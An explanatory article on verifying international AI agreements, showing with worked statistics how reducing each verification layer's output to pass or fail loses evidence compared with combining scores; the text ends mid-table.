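# What is lost when privacy-preserving AI verification reports only pass or fail

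## What does a verification layer tell the inspector?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on satellite photographs and visiting inspectors. For advanced AI, inspectors would need to check a computation running on thousands of chips inside a guarded building, and researchers have proposed a range of equipment for checking it without exposing its contents. In many of these proposals, only a pass, a fail or an alarm leaves the building. An agreement would probably rely on several such checks at once, so the statistical question is how much less able an inspector is to catch a violation when combining these results instead of the measurements behind them.

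### What an agreement might require, and why states would keep the doors shut

The United States and China, the two governments most concerned, have so far agreed to little that anyone could check. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on what both now call super intelligence, along with a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

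Researchers have drafted far more demanding terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, the proposal centres on verification. A typical rule in this literature is a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible, so that all computing capacity above it needs checking. Other rules concern the work itself. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), imagines a whitelist of models that may run and a blacklist of uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, and argues that a total of computing operations gives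 little evidence of whether such rules are being followed. An inspector would need evidence about individual computing jobs.

Evidence of compliance is closely tied to secrets. The party being checked is called the prover and the party checking it the verifier, terms this field borrowed from computer security. To demonstrate compliance, a prover would have to account for its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), its training data and its code. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They also assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier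 is a hostile government working with its own companies to steal whatever the inspection lets them reach.

The confidentiality boundary therefore keeps sensitive data inside and lets only agreed outputs out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why those outputs should be very small. If the verifier's test questions must stay hidden so that the prover can't prepare for them, the prover needs some other assurance that the test won't leak its secrets. A test that can output only "pass" or "fail" can leak almost no information.

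### Six layers

Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, sort verification mechanisms into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully built, verify compliance on its own.

1. **On-chip security features.** The prover's AI chips run only approved system software and keep signed records of their own workloads for confidential analysis. This gives the clearest view of what a chip did, but researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers.
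2. **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. An analysis then looks for discrepancies with the work that the prover declared.
3. **Analog sensors.** Meters outside the chips record quantities such as power draw. Trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work, and the verifier checks whether that work accounts for the total the meters imply.
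4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees get a protected and possibly paid way to report violations.
5. **Interviews.** The verifier questions staff within an agreed scope, on the theory that many people struggle to keep up the same lie.
6. **National intelligence.** States go on using human sources, intercepted signals and hacking, for which they need nobody's cooperation.

Some of these layers give much more definite evidence than others. A signed certificate from a chip is either valid or invalid. A power meter gives a quantity with an error bar, and Baker and colleagues think that off-chip methods in general suit agreements in which a relatively small fraction of unaccounted computing is tolerable. An interview gives the inspector an impression. Reporting a meter reading or an interview as a pass or a fail requires choosing a cutoff among ambiguous results.

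### What leaves the building in one design

In Cankaya's system overview, the verifier receives only hashes of the prover's network traffic. Network taps on the links between the prover's AI servers and the outside cut the traffic into groups of packets and run each group through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of digits. Changing the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data. The taps don't send timestamps, because their last digits could be used to leak information, so each side records for itself when a hash arrived.

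The hashes serve as commitments, which are short digests that fix data now so that someone can check it later without having seen it in the meantime. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the tap, describes how the prover protects itself. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover the same stream that the verifier receives, and the prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the stream contains nothing else.

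Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment on its own premises. If the data are missing or do not match, the prover fails the challenge. Otherwise the computers inside re-run the work and screen it against the rules. The default output is minimal. If the environment finds no problem, it releases only the hashes the verifier asked about, and if it finds one, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The prover's and the verifier's computers must agree before any result leaves. A disagreement blocks the release and starts an investigation. Because a deliberately provoked fault could leak one bit, Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a budget for faults.

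The verifier also installs sensors that listen for suspicious radio or acoustic emissions from the servers, which might mean that someone is sneaking data past the taps. These sensors transmit only an alarm and, unlike the third layer above, do not estimate how much computing goes on. The prover can choose to add public labels such as "these hashes belong to a file download".

The verifier accumulates hashes, which by themselves contain no evidence for or against compliance. The verifier also receives a clean or flagged result from each audit, and either an alarm or no alarm from the sensors.

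A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. In the general form Cankaya gives, the prover shows that it knows a secret $w$ for which a public computation $C$ satisfies $C(x, w) = y$, while the verifier sees only $x$ and $y$. If the secret is the model's weights, a prover could show that a certain answer came from a certain computation without handing over the weights. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan because producing them for large models still takes a lot of computation.

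A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs known code and signs a report of what it ran. Baker and colleagues describe how this works under the industry's name for it, Confidential Computing. The parties encrypt their data and give access only to one program on particular hardware, and they can read the program's code beforehand. The hardware runs the program without leaking the data, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations this way with the AI company Anthropic. Cankaya's design avoids such chips, on the grounds that rival states will not trust each other's supply chains.

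Nuclear inspectors have an older tool of this kind, the information barrier, which takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed result, often a red or green light.

### Readings, scores and thresholds

For decades, engineers have studied how to combine many small reports, mostly for networks of wireless sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work, and its basic set-up applies directly here. The first hypothesis is that the prover complies, and the second is that there is a violation. A layer takes a noisy reading $x$, which could occur under either hypothesis.

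What matters about a reading is its likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{violation})}{p(x \mid \text{compliance})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 10 means that a layer's reading is ten times more probable if the prover is cheating than if it is not. The ideal score is the logarithm of this ratio, which gives a graded measure of suspicion and can be added to the logarithms from separate layers. A pass/fail layer reports fail if its score is above a threshold and pass otherwise.

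Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the layer flags a compliant party. The detection rate is the chance that it flags a real violation, and the miss rate is one minus that. False alarms are serious between rival states. Cankaya warns that a failed hash check does not show whether a cheat or a stray cosmic ray caused it, and that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as deliberate.

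If the verifier relies on a single layer to decide whether to accuse, reducing that layer's score to pass or fail does not make the decision worse, provided the layer applies the right threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test with the same permitted false-alarm rate detects more violations than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The verifier can only accuse or not accuse, so seeing the score as well would not improve the decision.

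### Two passes that add up to a fail

The problem arises when there is a second layer. Suppose that a verifier watches a data centre through a power meter and a network tap, and that each layer's reading, x, is measured in units of its ordinary day-to-day scatter. Suppose also that compliant sites average 0 and sites with a hidden training run average 2, with the same bell-shaped scatter. The score for a reading is then $\ln \Lambda = 2x - 2$. If each layer reports a fail when x is above 2.33, it wrongly fails 1% of compliant sites and misses 63% of sites with a hidden run.

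One day both layers read exactly 2. A compliant site produces a reading that high on about one day in 44, and a reading of 2 is about 7.4 times as probable under a violation as under compliance, so each reading is grounds for mild suspicion. Neither reaches the threshold, so both layers report pass.

A verifier who could see the two scores would add them, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, and find the pair of readings about 55 times more probable under a violation. That should raise an initial 5% estimate of the chance of cheating to about 74%. A verifier who sees only two passes should instead lower the estimate to about 2%, because passes are somewhat more common at compliant sites (99% of days, against 63% at violating sites). The two passes therefore leave the verifier further from the 74% estimate than no report would.

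The multiplication is valid only if the two layers' errors are independent of each other, both when the prover complies and when it doesn't. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they mean that the layers' assurances rest on different assumptions, which is a weaker condition. For example, a heat wave that raises the power bill at an honest site might also disturb other instruments.

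### Three places to combine the evidence

The verifier with two passes has used hard fusion, which combines the layers' pass/fail answers into one verdict. The simplest such rules, called k-of-n rules, raise the alarm when at least $k$ of the $n$ layers report a fail. Better rules weight each answer by that layer's known error rates. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the best-known rule of this kind, the Chair–Varshney rule, is optimal only given the information left in the pass/fail answers.

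Soft fusion computes the verdict from the layers' scores. In the example, a soft rule that raises an alarm whenever the two readings sum to more than 3.29 has a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, and that day's sum of 4 triggers it. The hard rule, which needs a fail from only one layer, has a combined false-alarm rate of 2% and does not raise an alarm that day. Readings of 2.4 and 0 would trigger the hard rule but not the soft one. That pair is only about twice as probable under a violation as without one, so the hard rule's alarm would be weak evidence of a violation. Quantised reports, in which each layer sends its score rounded to a few levels, fall between hard and soft fusion.

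Raw-data fusion analyses the layers' original measurements together. It can find patterns that no single layer's score contains, such as bursts of power use while the network is idle.

Wireless networks use one-bit reports because longer messages take more bandwidth and battery. In AI verification, an extra digit is easy to send, and the concern is what the other side could learn from it. A prover may also try to keep its readings below a detector's threshold, which a radio signal does not do. Cankaya notes that an attacker can practice in secret on replicas of the verification equipment until a method works reliably. A prover that knew the thresholds would have a strong reason to spread a violation across the layers so that each reading stayed below its threshold. Baker and colleagues anticipate one version of this, in which small violations in separate categories add up to a large one,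 and suggest setting the limit for each category at about half the overall limit.

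## When does a pass or fail lose nothing?

A prover that knows a layer's threshold can try to stay just below it, but some checks have no threshold. When the prover feeds stored data into Cankaya's evaluation environment, the data's hash either matches the one the verifier already holds or it doesn't. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that altered data would match by accident is about $10^{-77}$. Because changing one character of the data scrambles the whole hash, a near miss means nothing either, and a pass or fail gives the verifier everything this check can reveal.

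### Checks that are almost never wrong

Cryptographers rate a proof system by its soundness error, the largest chance that a prover can get a false statement accepted. A common target is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If a prover had submitted a billion false proofs every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any had passed would be about one in a trillion. Proofs of true statements almost always pass. A pass or fail therefore settles whether the statement is true, and a graded score would add nothing.

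Digital signatures are about as reliable, as long as nobody can forge them. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An inspection system should use the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. With a weaker scheme, a forged signature would look like any other pass, and the verifier could not tell from the passes that the error rate had risen.

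### Why a report can't hold more evidence than the reading

Suppose a layer takes a reading $x$ and turns it into a report $t$ by some procedure that does not itself depend on whether the prover is cheating. Let $D(x)$ be the average of $\ln \Lambda(x)$, the ideal score, when there is a violation. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence a reading supplies on average. The data-processing inequality states that

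$$D(t) \le D(x)$$

No rounding, averaging or clever analysis of a reading can add evidence to it. To see where evidence goes missing, split the total in two:

$$D(x) = D(t) + \mathbb{E}_t\big[D(x \mid t)\big]$$

The last term is the evidence left in the reading once the verifier knows the report, averaged over the reports that a violating site would produce. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the likelihood ratio is the same for every reading that leads to the same report.

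The power meter with its threshold at 2.33 does not meet that condition. A reading just over the threshold is about 14 times as probable under a violation as under compliance, a reading of 3 is 55 times as probable, and a reading of 4 is 400 times as probable. All of them are reported as "fail", and a fail is 37 times as probable under a violation as under compliance. That figure is the average of the ratios for all failing readings, weighted by how often each reading occurs at compliant sites. Reporting only pass or fail reduces $D$ from 2 to about 1.06. The hash check meets the condition, since all mismatches are equally strong evidence of a violation and all matches are equally strong evidence of compliance.

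Whether a pass-or-fail report loses information depends on which two hypotheses the verifier wants to tell apart. The same report can be complete evidence for one question and poor evidence for another, so information can be lost even when the proof is nearly perfect.

### The threshold inside the statement

Baker and colleagues give two examples of technical rules that inspectors might verify: that training used fewer than X operations, or that a model's score on a risk evaluation is below Y. A zero-knowledge proof can establish either claim with an error of $10^{-39}$, but the verifier still won't know how far below the threshold the value is.

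A pass or fail loses nothing if the only question is whether the declared total broke the rule. Suppose a treaty capped training at $10^{25}$ operations, the figure above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. One developer uses $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, one per cent under the cap, and another uses $10^{24}$. Both prove that they are under the cap, and the verifier receives identical passes. A third developer that used $1.01 \times 10^{25}$ would fail, although its model would probably perform much like the first developer's. Baker and colleagues note that small differences in computing tend to go with small differences in performance.

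The verifier will also want to know whether a developer hid some of the work, and the two passes are not equivalent for that purpose. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) presents a design for proving facts about a large training run, which includes a check for hidden work. The developer commits to its dataset before training. Later the verifier picks random points in the run and asks for proof that the data used there came from the committed set. If the developer secretly trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, each request lands on declared data with probability $1/\alpha$, and all $Q$ requests do so with probability $\alpha^{-Q}$.

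To reach the cap, the developer at $10^{24}$ would have to train on ten times as much data as it declared, and two requests would catch that 99% of the time. The developer at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ would need only about 1% more data than it declared, and catching that 99% of the time would take 459 requests. A verifier who sees only that both developers passed does not know which one should be checked more closely.

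In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each proof adds the latest step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is within the cap, which takes one addition and one comparison. Their draft makes the running total public, so the verifier would see the one per cent margin. The same method can prove that a quantity equals a given value or that it is no greater than that value. A developer that wanted to hide its model's size would push for the second kind of proof, which would work just as well cryptographically.

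Evaluations have an additional problem, because a test score is only an estimate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. Auditors can then request the result of any function of the committed weights and data. Suppose an auditor checks whether the model answers fewer than half of 500 dangerous questions correctly. A model that would get 52% right over an unlimited supply of such questions would pass about 17% of the time by luck. The proof shows with near certainty that the model got fewer than 250 right on this test, but it doesn't reduce that 17% chance.

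Sometimes the difficult judgement falls outside the proof. A trusted execution environment signs a hash of the program it launched. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that somebody still has to read or test that program to find out whether it follows the policy. Cankaya similarly distinguishes checking that a model is on an approved list, which has a definite answer, from deciding whether its outputs amount to a forbidden use, which takes judgement.

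### When a re-run doesn't match exactly

A verifier can check a declared computation by re-running it on the same inputs and comparing the results, but even an honest re-run can give a slightly different answer. AI chips round each intermediate result, so the answer depends on the order of the additions. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A chip running thousands of threads adds numbers in whatever order the threads finish, and that order can change between runs.

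Baker and colleagues list several other causes. For example, some models send an input to one of several sub-networks depending on what else the chip is processing.

The verifier can instead accept any re-run that differs from the original by less than some tolerance $\delta$, which makes the check a statistical test. The small differences produced by honest re-runs can overlap with those produced by a slightly altered model. Reporting only "within $\delta$" doesn't distinguish a difference of zero from one just under $\delta$, although the second may be much stronger evidence of a violation. Such tests on language models can still reach high confidence.

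Proof systems can also build in the tolerance. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, generalises a standard method for proving that a long sum has a claimed value, so that it accepts approximately correct sums. Its soundness error, the chance of accepting a false claim, depends on $\delta/\Delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\Delta$ is how far the claim is from the truth. A wildly wrong claim has almost no chance of acceptance, but one that is only a few tolerances out has a better chance. A pass is therefore stronger evidence against large errors than against small ones, and a verifier who sees only pass or fail doesn't know how large any error is.

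Cankaya would rather remove the tolerance. If the prover records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the work between chips and how many requests it processed together, another computer can reproduce the original order of additions. Only the number of requests changes while a model is serving users, and it can be logged as a single whole number. Cankaya has demonstrated such a replay for a small open model, Qwen3 4B. The comparison can then be bit for bit again, so there is no need to choose $\delta$.

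### Proving the training run itself

Zero-knowledge proofs have mostly avoided this rounding problem by proving a different computation. They work on whole numbers, so their designers convert a model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of decimal places. In figures Cankaya quotes, the conversion raises the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof covers the converted model, and linking the proof to what the chips computed again requires a tolerance.

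Proofs of training are harder than proofs about a model's answers because they must cover a very long chain of weight updates. Garg and colleagues set out the idea in 2023 and measured which parts take the most resources. A later system, Kaizen, improved the way proofs of many steps are combined. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) extends benchmarks to fourteen language-model configurations with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Its tests time each operation separately on synthetic fixed-point data and add up the times for each model, so they don't prove a complete training run.

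Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the chips' own arithmetic, rounding included. It would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to its data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, and a network tap hashes the traffic between servers.
3. Once these records are frozen, the verifier reveals which steps it has picked to audit. It chose a secret random seed beforehand, so the developer could not have known where to behave.
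4. The developer re-runs those steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that randomly sampled numbers match the frozen hashes and follow from their inputs, down to the last bit.

This removes $\delta$ from the statement if the developer makes its training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by between 1.6% and 8.2%. The check is still statistical, because checking every multiplication would take far too much computation. If the verifier randomly samples 4,605 entries in a table of results, it would miss a falsification of 1% of the entries with probability $10^{-20}$, and a falsification of 0.1% about 1% of the time.

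Whole steps matter more. If the verifier audits 1,000 steps and 1% of all steps are false, it has a $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ chance of missing them all. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the audit would miss it 99% of the time. The paper describes the scheme as good enough for detection but doesn't offer cryptographic certainty about the whole run. That is probably adequate for a rule on total computing, since nobody gains much by cheating on a single step.

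The proposal is still a plan, with a working prototype estimated to be about three years away. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the half of training that computes how to change the weights, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. If there is a fundamental obstacle to such a proof, the protocol will need redesigning.

### Three ways to fail an audit

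A check can be exact and still lose information if its "fail" covers several kinds of event. Cankaya's audits can end early for any of these reasons:

- **Missing data.** The prover can't supply data that match a hash, and fails outright.
- **A re-run that doesn't match.** The hashes are fine, but repeating the computation gives a different output. The prover may have described the job falsely or run another one, or the equipment may have a fault.
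- **Devices that disagree.** The prover's and the verifier's computers reach different verdicts.

Each of these suggests a different party is at fault. The verifier might even have caused a disagreement by rigging a computer to give a wrong answer, which would leak one bit.

Some invented rates show what merging them costs. The last column assumes that the verifier began with a 1% suspicion of cheating.

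| Event | Per 100,000 audits, compliant prover | Per 100,000 audits, cheating prover | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 1 | 300 | 300 | 75% |
| Re-run doesn't match | 15 | 600 | 40 | 29% |
| Devices disagree | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1% |
| Any of these, shown as "fail" | 30 | 914 | 30 | 24% |

A verifier who sees only "fail" will be too lenient about missing data and will suspect an innocent prover when two computers disagree. The reasons for failure have different likelihood ratios, so the equality condition does not hold. Reporting the reason would fix this loss, and two bits are enough to encode a clean result and three kinds of failure.

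The response should also depend on why the check failed. If the devices disagree, engineers should examine them. If a re-run doesn't match, repeating it will expose any temporary fault in the verifier's equipment. If data are missing, there is nothing to repeat, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues insist that the verifier must reject the run and never draw a replacement sample. Otherwise a cheating developer could claim to have lost the records whenever the verifier sampled a false step. The drawback is that an honest developer with a broken disk also fails.

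Repeating the re-run will not help if the fault happened during the original training. Chips occasionally return a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong number goes into the frozen record, and no correct re-run can reproduce it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or between 100 and 1,000 events in a very large run.

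Suppose 120 events are scattered over 100,000 steps, and each one causes a mismatch when its step is re-run. A verifier who audits 1,000 steps should then expect 1.2 mismatches from an honest developer, and about 70% of honest runs would have at least one. A developer who falsified 1% of the steps would have about 11. If the audit reports only whether there were any mismatches, the verifier can hardly tell the two developers apart. A one-bit report that instead fails runs with five or more mismatches would wrongly flag 0.8% of honest runs and miss 1.3% of falsified ones.

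The right cutoff depends heavily on how often chips make errors. For random memory errors, a narrower kind of fault, Baker and colleagues cite studies that found one to thirty per billion device-hours. At that rate, the same run would probably have none. A cheater could also exploit the uncertainty about the error rate by keeping false steps few enough to look like hardware errors.

A count of mismatches would not be enough to distinguish natural faults from falsified steps. Natural faults should occur at random or cluster around a failing memory chip or an overheated machine, while falsified steps might occur where they serve the purposes of whoever falsified them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a statistical test for such patterns as an open problem, and the test would require the location and time of each mismatch.

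## How much do combined error rates suffer when each layer reports one bit?

Readings from power meters, traffic analysis and interviews can make an honest site look slightly suspicious or a cheating one look normal. Suppose a verifier has five layers of this kind at one data centre. If the site is compliant, each layer's reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A violation raises the mean to 1.5 in every layer without changing the standard deviation. The layers' errors are independent, and the two governments have agreed that the combined verdict may wrongly flag a compliant site 1% of the time.

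On its own, a layer of this quality detects only 20% of violations when its threshold is set at 2.33, which keeps its false-alarm rate at 1%.

### Adding the scores

For these bell curves, the ideal score of a reading $x$ is $\ln\Lambda = 1.5x - 1.125$. A verifier who receives all five scores can add them. The total depends only on $S$, the sum of the readings, so soft fusion here means raising the alarm when $S$ is too high.

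At a compliant site, $S$ averages 0. Variances of independent readings add, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Since $S$ is normally distributed, limiting false alarms to 1% puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above 0, at $2.326 \times 2.24 = 5.20$. Under a violation, $S$ averages 7.5, which is 1.03 standard deviations above the threshold, so the verifier detects 84.8% of violations.

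For $n$ equal layers whose averages each rise by $\mu$, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is

$$P_D = \Phi(\mu\sqrt{n} - 2.326)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a normal reading comes out less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. Five layers with a shift of 1.5 are as good as one layer with a shift of $1.5\sqrt{5} \approx 3.35$.

### Counting the fails

Now each layer reports only pass or fail, and the verifier raises the alarm when at least $k$ of the five report fail. Let $p$ be the chance that one layer fails a compliant site. To keep the combined rate at 1%, $p$ has to satisfy

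$$\sum_{i=k}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{5-i}=0.01$$

Solving for $p$ gives the layer's threshold, which determines $q$, the chance that the layer reports a fail for a violating site. Replacing $p$ with $q$ on the left-hand side gives the combined detection rate. For the 3-of-5 rule, $p$ is 10.6%, the threshold is 1.25 and $q$ is 59.9%, so the rule detects 68.0% of violations.

| Rule | Threshold for each layer | One layer's false-alarm rate | One layer's detection rate | Combined detection rate | Combined miss rate |
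|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores added | none (sum above 5.20) | – | – | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| 3 of 5 fail | 1.25 | 10.6% | 59.9% | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| 4 of 5 fail | 0.77 | 22.2% | 76.9% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| 2 of 5 fail | 1.84 | 3.3% | 36.6% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| All 5 fail | 0.26 | 39.8% | 89.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Any 1 fails | 2.88 | 0.2% | 8.4% | 35.6% | 64.4% |

Even the best of the votes misses about twice as many violations as the sum does. The verifier uses the same five instruments and makes the same number of false accusations in every row.

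One-bit reports can miss violations that the full readings would point to. Suppose all five layers read 1.2 on the same day, just under the 3-of-5 rule's threshold of 1.25, so every layer reports pass. Five passes are 55 times more probable at a compliant site than at a violating one, so a verifier who sees only the passes should be reassured. But the readings sum to 6.0, and a compliant site produces a sum that high only about 0.4% of the time. Together, the five readings are 29 times more probable at a violating site than at a compliant one.

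The vote can also err in the other direction. If three layers read 1.3 and the others read −0.5 and −1.0, the 3-of-5 rule raises an alarm, even though the sum is only 2.4 and these readings are between seven and eight times more probable at a compliant site than at a violating one. Some of the 1% false-alarm rate that the governments agreed to tolerate therefore comes from readings that point towards compliance.

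### Why "any one layer" does worst

Raising the alarm when any one layer reports a fail is the worst rule in the table by a wide margin. The rule seems natural because Baker and colleagues intend each of their six layers to be sufficient alone.

This happens because all five layers share a 1% allowance of false alarms, so each can give a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. That raises the threshold to 2.88, while a violation brings the average reading only to 1.5, so each layer reports fail for just 8.4% of violations. This rule ignores agreement between the layers, which provides most of the evidence for this violation.

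A treaty's drafters might not notice that the layers share one false-alarm allowance, and might leave each layer at the 1% rate it would have alone. Flagging a site when any layer fails it would then detect more violations (68.1%), but would also flag 4.9% of compliant sites. Adding the layers' scores would detect 95.5% of violations at the same 4.9% false-alarm rate.

Requiring all five layers to fail has the opposite weakness. Each layer now flags 89.3% of violations, but a cheater passes if even one layer's reading is low by chance.

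### A violation that shows in one place

The comparison so far favours the sum because the violation raises every reading by the same amount. Some violations would affect the readings unequally. If an informant reports a secret data centre, for example, the meters and taps at the declared site will still read normally.

To compare the two kinds fairly, suppose that a violation raises the average of one layer by 3.35 and leaves the other four at 0, so that the total evidence, measured by the $D$ of the previous section, is the same as before. The verifier does not know in advance which layer will shift. Compliant sites behave as before, so the thresholds do not change.

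| Rule | Detection rate, violation spread over five layers | Detection rate, violation in one unknown layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores added | 84.8% | 20.4% |
| 3 of 5 fail | 68.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 of 5 fail | 67.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 of 5 fail | 60.2% | 11.7% |
| All 5 fail | 56.7% | 2.5% |
| Any 1 fails | 35.6% | 68.6% |

The any-one rule goes from worst to best, and every other rule detects far fewer violations than before. A sum adds the noise of four uninformative readings to the one informative reading, and a 3-of-5 vote detects the violation only if two false alarms accompany the real one. The any-one rule is close to the right rule for this case.

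A verifier with all five scores is still at no disadvantage here, because it could always apply the any-one rule. The plain sum is the wrong formula for this violation. A verifier who knew which layer to watch would detect 84.8%, so part of the shortfall comes from not knowing where to look, and more detailed reports would not remove that part.

The prover can choose whether to concentrate the traces of a violation in one layer or spread them across layers. It has a reason to concentrate them if it knows that the verifier adds scores, and to spread them if it knows that any single fail raises the alarm. A verifier that sees the scores can guard against both by allowing half a per cent of false alarms from the sum and half a per cent from any single extreme score, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below 1%. This rule detects at least 78% of the spread-out violations and at least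 60% of the concentrated ones, while each vote in the table detects at most 36% of the kind it is worse at detecting.

Exact checks such as hash matching, covered in the previous section, use almost none of the false-alarm allowance once the parties have ruled out faulty equipment. It therefore makes sense for a single failed exact check to raise the alarm, whatever rule the verifier applies to the noisier layers.

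### Where the comparison comes from

Engineers first studied this problem for military surveillance, where scattered radars and sonars had to reach a joint verdict over links that could not carry all their data. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended classical hypothesis testing to sensors that decide separately but work as a team. If one sensor becomes stricter, the best threshold for its partner changes, even though the two never communicate.

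In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986), Chair and Varshney took the detectors as given and worked out how a central office should combine their decisions, which Tenney and Sandell had not done. The resulting weighted vote is the Chair–Varshney rule mentioned in the first section.

Numerical comparisons of votes with full data go back at least to *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987). Their example had four identical sensors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. When the central office raised the alarm if at least two of the four sensors did, it got 1.4% false alarms and detected 99.95% of targets. Summing the raw readings, which here is equivalent to adding scores, gave 0.1% false alarms and 99.98% detection.

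The two schemes differ in both false alarms and misses, which makes the loss hard to see directly. If both are allowed 1.4% false alarms, the sum misses about 6 targets in a million and the vote misses about 480. That is 80 times as many, but with sensors this good both miss rates are so low that few people would notice the difference.

The loss therefore depends heavily on how strong the layers are. Abdelkader and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that one-bit reports lose most when the signal is weak relative to the noise. The five-layer example fits this if the loss is measured as a proportion. When a violation shifts each reading by 0.5, adding the scores detects 11.3% of violations and the 3-of-5 vote detects 8.0%, a difference of about 40%. At a shift of 1.5, adding the scores detects 25% more than the vote, and at 2.5 the rates are 99.9% and 99.0%. In percentage points, however,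 the loss is largest at intermediate shifts, where the layers together are good enough to be worth installing but a single layer is still unreliable.

Thomopoulos and colleagues also proved that at least three identical sensors are needed before voting improves on one of them, if the false-alarm rate has to stay the same. Two are not enough. Take the power meter and network tap from the first section, for which a violation raises the average to 2 and each threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the verifier can accuse whenever both fail and toss a coin when they disagree:

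$$0.01^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.01$$

The detection rate follows the same formula and comes out at 37%, the same as either layer alone, so the second layer doesn't improve detection. A test on the sum of the two scores would detect 69%. If the designers can lower both thresholds until each layer gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and then flag only when both layers report a fail, the pair detects 58%.

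*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a review of the field, reports that when the sensors' errors are independent, the best procedure applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio at each sensor and another at the centre. It also reports a proof that the any-one and all-must-fail rules are not the best choice when there are many sensors.

The best thresholds are hard to find. Even if an extra fail can never cancel an alarm, there are 7,581 ways to turn five layers' pass/fail answers into a verdict, and each has its own best set of thresholds. Using the same threshold at every layer reduces the search to the k-of-n rules in the table. Viswanathan and Varshney cite examples in which identical sensors do better with different thresholds, but they say that using identical thresholds often loses little or nothing. The 68.0% is therefore the best that equal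 thresholds can achieve, and unequal ones might improve on it slightly.

### The false-alarm rates a vote can reach

The first table assumes that designers can reset every threshold to suit the rule. They may not be able to, for example if a treaty annex fixes the thresholds or if sealed hardware contains them. Suppose that each of the five layers arrives with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The verifier can then choose only how many fails to require:

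| Fails required | Combined false-alarm rate | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 39.3% |

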